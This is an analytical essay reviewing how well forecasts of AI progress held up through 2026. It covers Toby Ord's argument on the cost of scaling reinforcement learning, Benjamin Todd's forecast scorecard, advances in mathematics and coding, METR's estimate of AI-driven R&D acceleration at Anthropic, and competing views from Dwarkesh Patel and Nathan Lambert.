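In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, questioned whether RL could keep improving models even where answers are easy to check. He began with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A 100-fold increase in test-time compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, as the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

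Ord also separated two effects of RL. It makes a model somewhat better at reasoning of a given length, and it lets the model make good use of a much longer chain of thought. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the earlier model it probably came from. The reasoning model was only slightly better at equal length, and most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. This matters for cost because a company pays for longer chains of thought every time somebody asks a question, whereas it pays for training only once.

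He then estimated how much RL would match one step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4:

1. Each step used about 100 times more pretraining computation.
2. Earlier studies, including the Epoch AI estimate that Todd had used, suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute.
3. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute does. A 1,000-fold increase is three of them, so RL needs six, or a 1,000,000-fold increase.

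On these figures, the gain from RL is easy to calculate:

GPT-sized steps = log₁₀(increase in RL computation) ÷ 6

Todd's 1,000-fold increase is three of the six tenfold increases that Ord equates with a GPT step, so it gives half a step, equivalent to about ten times more pretraining. Even Todd's 40,000-fold figure, which includes efficiency gains that Ord did not count, gives only about three quarters of a step. But half a step can mean a large gain on a particular test. In OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in RL added about 15 points on the AIME, so a 1,000-fold increase would add about 45 points to a model with that much room to improve. Ord's rate for the AIME comes fairly directly from published charts, but his conversion into GPT steps is, as he acknowledged, an educated guess.

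Until then, companies could scale up RL cheaply because they had started with so little of it. In Ord's example, o3 may have used ten times more RL than o1 while total training costs rose by only about a tenth. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training costs by 5.5. xAI suggested it had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. A further 1,000,000-fold increase would require replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected another jump or two in reasoning ability before scaling RL stopped being cheap.

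### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from RL come largely through longer chains of thought, but adds that RL lets models do things they could not do before with any amount of thinking, including many of METR's tasks. It calls the data behind the 10,000-fold figure thin, because the slopes were read off a few points on charts without numbers. Ord had partly addressed this by finding a later version of the o1 chart that gives relative amounts of computation.

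A stronger reply is that the slope can change. Epoch AI cites a study in which a newer RL method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, though the study used far less computation than o1 or o3. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether they have doubled their slope, but if they have, a GPT-sized step would take a 1,000-fold increase in computation instead of a 1,000,000-fold one, and Todd's compute budget would be enough for a whole step.

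The cost of long answers also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, and that December GPT-5.2 used 5 million to get about the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold each year.

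Ord had argued separately that the cost of running agents might be rising faster than the length of the tasks they could do. If so, METR's trend would depend on ever greater spending, and AI would become less competitive with human workers. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) points out that a longer task takes more computation, just as it takes a person more hours. He argues that the figure to watch is the cost of the AI as a share of what a human would cost.

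Anders Cairns Woodruff calculated that share from METR's data. When a model succeeded at tasks near its 50% time horizon, it typically cost about 3% as much as a person, and the share had not risen as models improved. Since 2024, horizons had doubled about every three months even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost. Woodruff also found a problem with Ord's method. Ord divided the budget needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon, but part of that budget pays for successes on much longer tasks. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10. Woodruff's figures somewhat understate AI's costs, because they mainly cover successful attempts, and failed attempts by o1 and o3 were also expensive. But even if the true share were several times 3%, AI would still cost much less than a person.

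Cunningham's METR note *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. This supports Todd on affordability but weakens his idea that customers could pay 100,000 times more to get the abilities of 2028 in 2026. The extra money would buy little if few tasks are possible only at great expense.

Ord's forecast was milder than his million-fold figure might suggest. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he wrote that RL could still grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. He expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. He also thought benchmarks had become a worse guide to other abilities, because companies apply RL to the skills they care about and can check.

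### After GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many journalists and academics took it as proof that progress had more or less stopped. Wiblin considers that view completely misguided, but people who followed AI closely also became less bullish. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, pushed its forecast back by one to two years after taking better account of how improvements get harder to find. Todd also became more cautious about mathematics. In March he extrapolated that FrontierMath scores would reach at least 50% by the end of 2026, but in August he forecast 32%.

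In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned whether AGI was close. AI companies were paying an industry to build tasks that trained models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that if models would soon learn on the job as people do, this was a waste of effort, and if they would not, AGI was not close. He described a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answered that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their work, which differs between laboratories and from day to day.

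The dilemma is a little too simple, because a company that expects models to learn on the job in three years still has products to sell until then. But Patel identified an ability, learning on the job, that none of Todd's four drivers obviously supplies. He thought models might take another 5 to 10 years to do this at a human level, and he expected AGI within a decade or two.

Patel found it very implausible that automated researchers could solve the problem sooner while lacking a child's ability to learn. One commenter replied that these researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research. If the solution is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, AI that writes all the code and analyses the experiments might cut that to 1 to 3 years. The commenter added that thousands of copies sharing what they learn could pick up many jobs faster than a person, even if each copy needs far more practice.

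## 2026: the forecasts compared with what happened

Many readers accused Todd of repeating the hype of AI company heads in his March 2025 article. In his review of 24 October 2026, Todd concluded that he had instead expected too little.

The figures in that article were extrapolations rather than formal forecasts. Todd now counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. His projection for the time horizon was too slow by about a year. He had projected six hours by the end of 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Todd's main claim, that all four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028, has held up so far.

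### The formal forecasts

In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts about AI from experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events). The table compares the numbers he gives in his review with those of other people and with the outcomes. Revenue figures are annualised.

| Question | Todd | Others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
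| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | Mostly lower | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming contest problems), end of 2026 | 23% | Lower on average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 6 hours (range 5–9) | Most said 3 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 12% by 2027 | Most said 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
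| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Superforecasters: $90 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $100 billion by July (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | 7% chance by December 2027 | AI researchers' median date: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd counts the two benchmarks as misses and the time horizon, work tasks and revenue as within his intervals. That score is provisional, because the time horizon and revenue questions don't resolve until the end of December. It also leaves out his 7% forecast on the maths problem. The event came 15 months before his deadline, and Todd calls the forecast "woefully off", though a single event can't prove a 7% forecast wrong.

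On FrontierMath, his rough projection from March 2025 was more accurate than the formal forecast he gave LEAP five months later. He describes his LEAP forecasts as rushed. Some of the jump from 40% to 94% may come from the corrected version of the benchmark that Epoch AI released in June 2026.

The revenue forecast is the only one Todd thinks may be too high. If it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, their revenue would have to grow 2.25-fold in the five months after July, a rate of about 7-fold a year. That rate is not absurd, since in the spring *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) put growth at 4.7-fold for 2025 and 8-fold annualised for the first months of 2026. But at the 2025 rate, $100 billion in July would become about $190 billion by the end of December, short of the forecast. In October, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below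 earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

Todd had also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and he says it hasn't.

### Who came closest

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and their forecasts for mathematics were decades too late. The 2054 date in the table comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

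Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18. *AI 2027* also did well, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario. Its revenue forecast was even too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario showed what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast, so the fact that events ran somewhat behind it counts only slightly against their forecasting.

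Some forecasts for 2025 were accurate, so "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong a summary. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. That forecast was higher than the one Todd gave LEAP for a year later. The survey forecasts were also about right on a test of AI research engineering, but somewhat low on computer use (60% against 72.6%) and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. The largest errors were in mathematics in 2026.

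### Why Todd was too slow

Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in the time horizon at about 10-fold a year, against about 3-fold before 2024. From o1's 40 minutes in December 2024, 14 months of growth gives 2.4 hours at the old rate and nearly 10 at the new one. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12. Splitting the difference was sensible given a few months of data, but the gap between two exponential trends soon becomes very large.

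His other mistake was to think of benchmark scores in percentage points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, Todd explains, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Doubling has to stop as scores approach 100%, so a more complete model is an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses one in its index of mathematical ability:

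chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises steadily, the score rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. We can recover the steady rise by converting each score p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A rise from 2% to 4% is then 0.71 units, 10% to 20% is 0.81, and 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

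The FrontierMath results look much less surprising on this scale. Scores rose from about 2% in November 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025, a gain of 3.5 units in 14 months. They then rose to 94% by September 2026, a gain of another 3.2 units in about nine months. That is roughly 40% faster, a real acceleration unless the corrected benchmark explains it, but not a break from the earlier trend. Todd says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

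### Mathematics and coding

Todd's February 2025 essay makes predictions up to February 2027, and those about mathematics have already come true. He thought it quite likely that AI would answer researcher-level questions, and possible that it would solve problems that had eluded humans. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution took 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

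AI improved quickly at mathematics. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and earlier in 2026 it solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though Patel notes that perhaps nobody had tried those problems before. It has done best where an answer is easy to check, such as finding a counterexample to a conjecture.

Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without either ability. Ord's point matters for what mathematicians will still do, but Todd predicted only that AI would answer questions and solve problems.

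For coding, Todd thought it quite likely that agents would have beyond-human abilities on tasks lasting several hours. The 12-hour time horizon falls in the 8-to-16-hour range he compared to having mid-level engineers on demand, and it arrived a year before his deadline. But a model with that horizon succeeds at 12-hour tasks only about half the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports Anthropic's figure that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

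The effect on a programmer's output is less clear. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down in early 2025, but newer models seem to speed developers up. METR no longer trusts its own trials, however, because some developers refuse to take part or hold back the work where they expect AI to help most. AI Forecast Ledger also lists a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

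The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in programming and other fields, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. That result predates the 2026 models, so it is a poor guide to how they handle the messier projects people pay for. Todd was right about well-specified coding tasks, and probably too cautious.

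### Science and AI research

Todd's prediction that AI would answer researcher-level science questions is plausible, but much less well supported than his prediction about mathematics. Models were already close to the top score on GPQA when he made his projections, and those questions have known answers. A new claim in biology or chemistry usually needs an experiment, which is slower and more expensive than checking a proof. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to make many discoveries in these sciences by connecting small fields whose researchers rarely talk to each other. He describes this as a phase still to come, and is unsure whether it will bring a new era of discovery or just speed up existing research.

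There is better evidence on Todd's expectation that AI would speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study. Over eleven weeks at the company, METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

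The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

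METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice. Outsiders can't easily check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, company figures also suggest that AI is contributing substantially. Patel reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

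Todd had put the chance that the feedback loop sustains itself at roughly 50%. A doubling in the rate of progress does not settle the question, because progress could then stay at the new rate. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for such acceleration by mid-July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

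Finally, Todd said that reinforcement learning and agents could lead straight to AGI by February 2027, though he did not expect it. They had not done so by early December 2026. The strongest evidence of progress comes from mathematics and programming, but AGI in Todd's sense would have to beat most people at most kinds of knowledge work.

### How much of this was reinforcement learning?

The timing fits Todd's account fairly well. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

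The fourth measure, based on a set of machine learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, a setup companies have not focused on in training. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where RL has the clearest rewards. That is what Todd's theory predicts, but it also means the acceleration may be narrower than it looks. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it is weak evidence by itself.

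Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released a preview of o1. Either the estimated date is imprecise or something other than reasoning models was already speeding up progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has published more direct evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares models' abilities with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. RL happens later and does not affect this number. If models with the same loss differ greatly in ability, the difference must come from something after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

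| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o because of better pretraining, while o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o because of post-training and the longer thinking it made possible. This is about the best support Todd's February 2025 argument could have, and it comes from the period he was writing about.

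Todd's account explains 2026 less well. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed data OpenAI had published on 13 of its models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would have taken more than a year at the old rate, and takes about two months at the new one. Anthropic may be seeing a similar acceleration. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the company's unreleased November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2.

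Ord and the post on METR's time horizons both predicted that progress would slow once RL became expensive. It has not slowed, but this does not show that these predictions were wrong about RL itself, because faster pretraining could be hiding diminishing returns from RL.

More computing power isn't the main explanation either. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has outpaced the growth in computation, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually guessed much higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* had already estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Algorithmic progress includes better pretraining methods as well as better RL, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from RL.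 Most likely, RL caused most of the jump in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining and AI-assisted research added a lot in 2026.

### Two views of what comes next

In December 2025, Patel thought human-level learning on the job might be 5 to 10 years away. He changed his mind dramatically during 2026, and now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects this to compress so much progress into a single year that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

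Patel's argument starts from mathematics, where AI has been best at problems that reward persistence and combining ideas from distant fields, and worst at inventing new theories. That is a serious limitation for mathematicians, because they want to understand things. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and it can find out by trying. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew its central idea, attention, before the 2017 paper, and a friend of his at an AI company thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas might find many such inventions.

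Nathan Lambert agrees with much of this. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, and thinks AI could automate much of pretraining research in two or three years. Agents can keep improving this work because it has clear measures, such as training speed or the cost of an answer. But he thinks this will make today's kind of model cheaper and easier to experiment with, rather than produce one that is "dramatically different in nature". He doubts that economically valuable superhuman abilities will appear outside mathematics and coding. He also sees room for ordinary improvement, because many of the training tasks that AI companies buy for RL are poor and could be fixed.

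Patel and Lambert disagree about whether success on measurable research problems will lead to abilities that are hard to measure. Patel's view depends on automated researchers discovering how to build a system that can learn any job, and the record in mathematics gives some reason to think they might. Lambert could point out that this discovery requires a good test of general ability, which researchers lack. METR's finding doesn't settle the disagreement, because much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A better test would be how quickly AI improves at work without clear answers, provided that companies had not trained it on similar tasks.

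The companies may also choose to slow down. Faisal reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. Kaplan wants companies to track how much AI is speeding up their research, and to let outside auditors check the figures.
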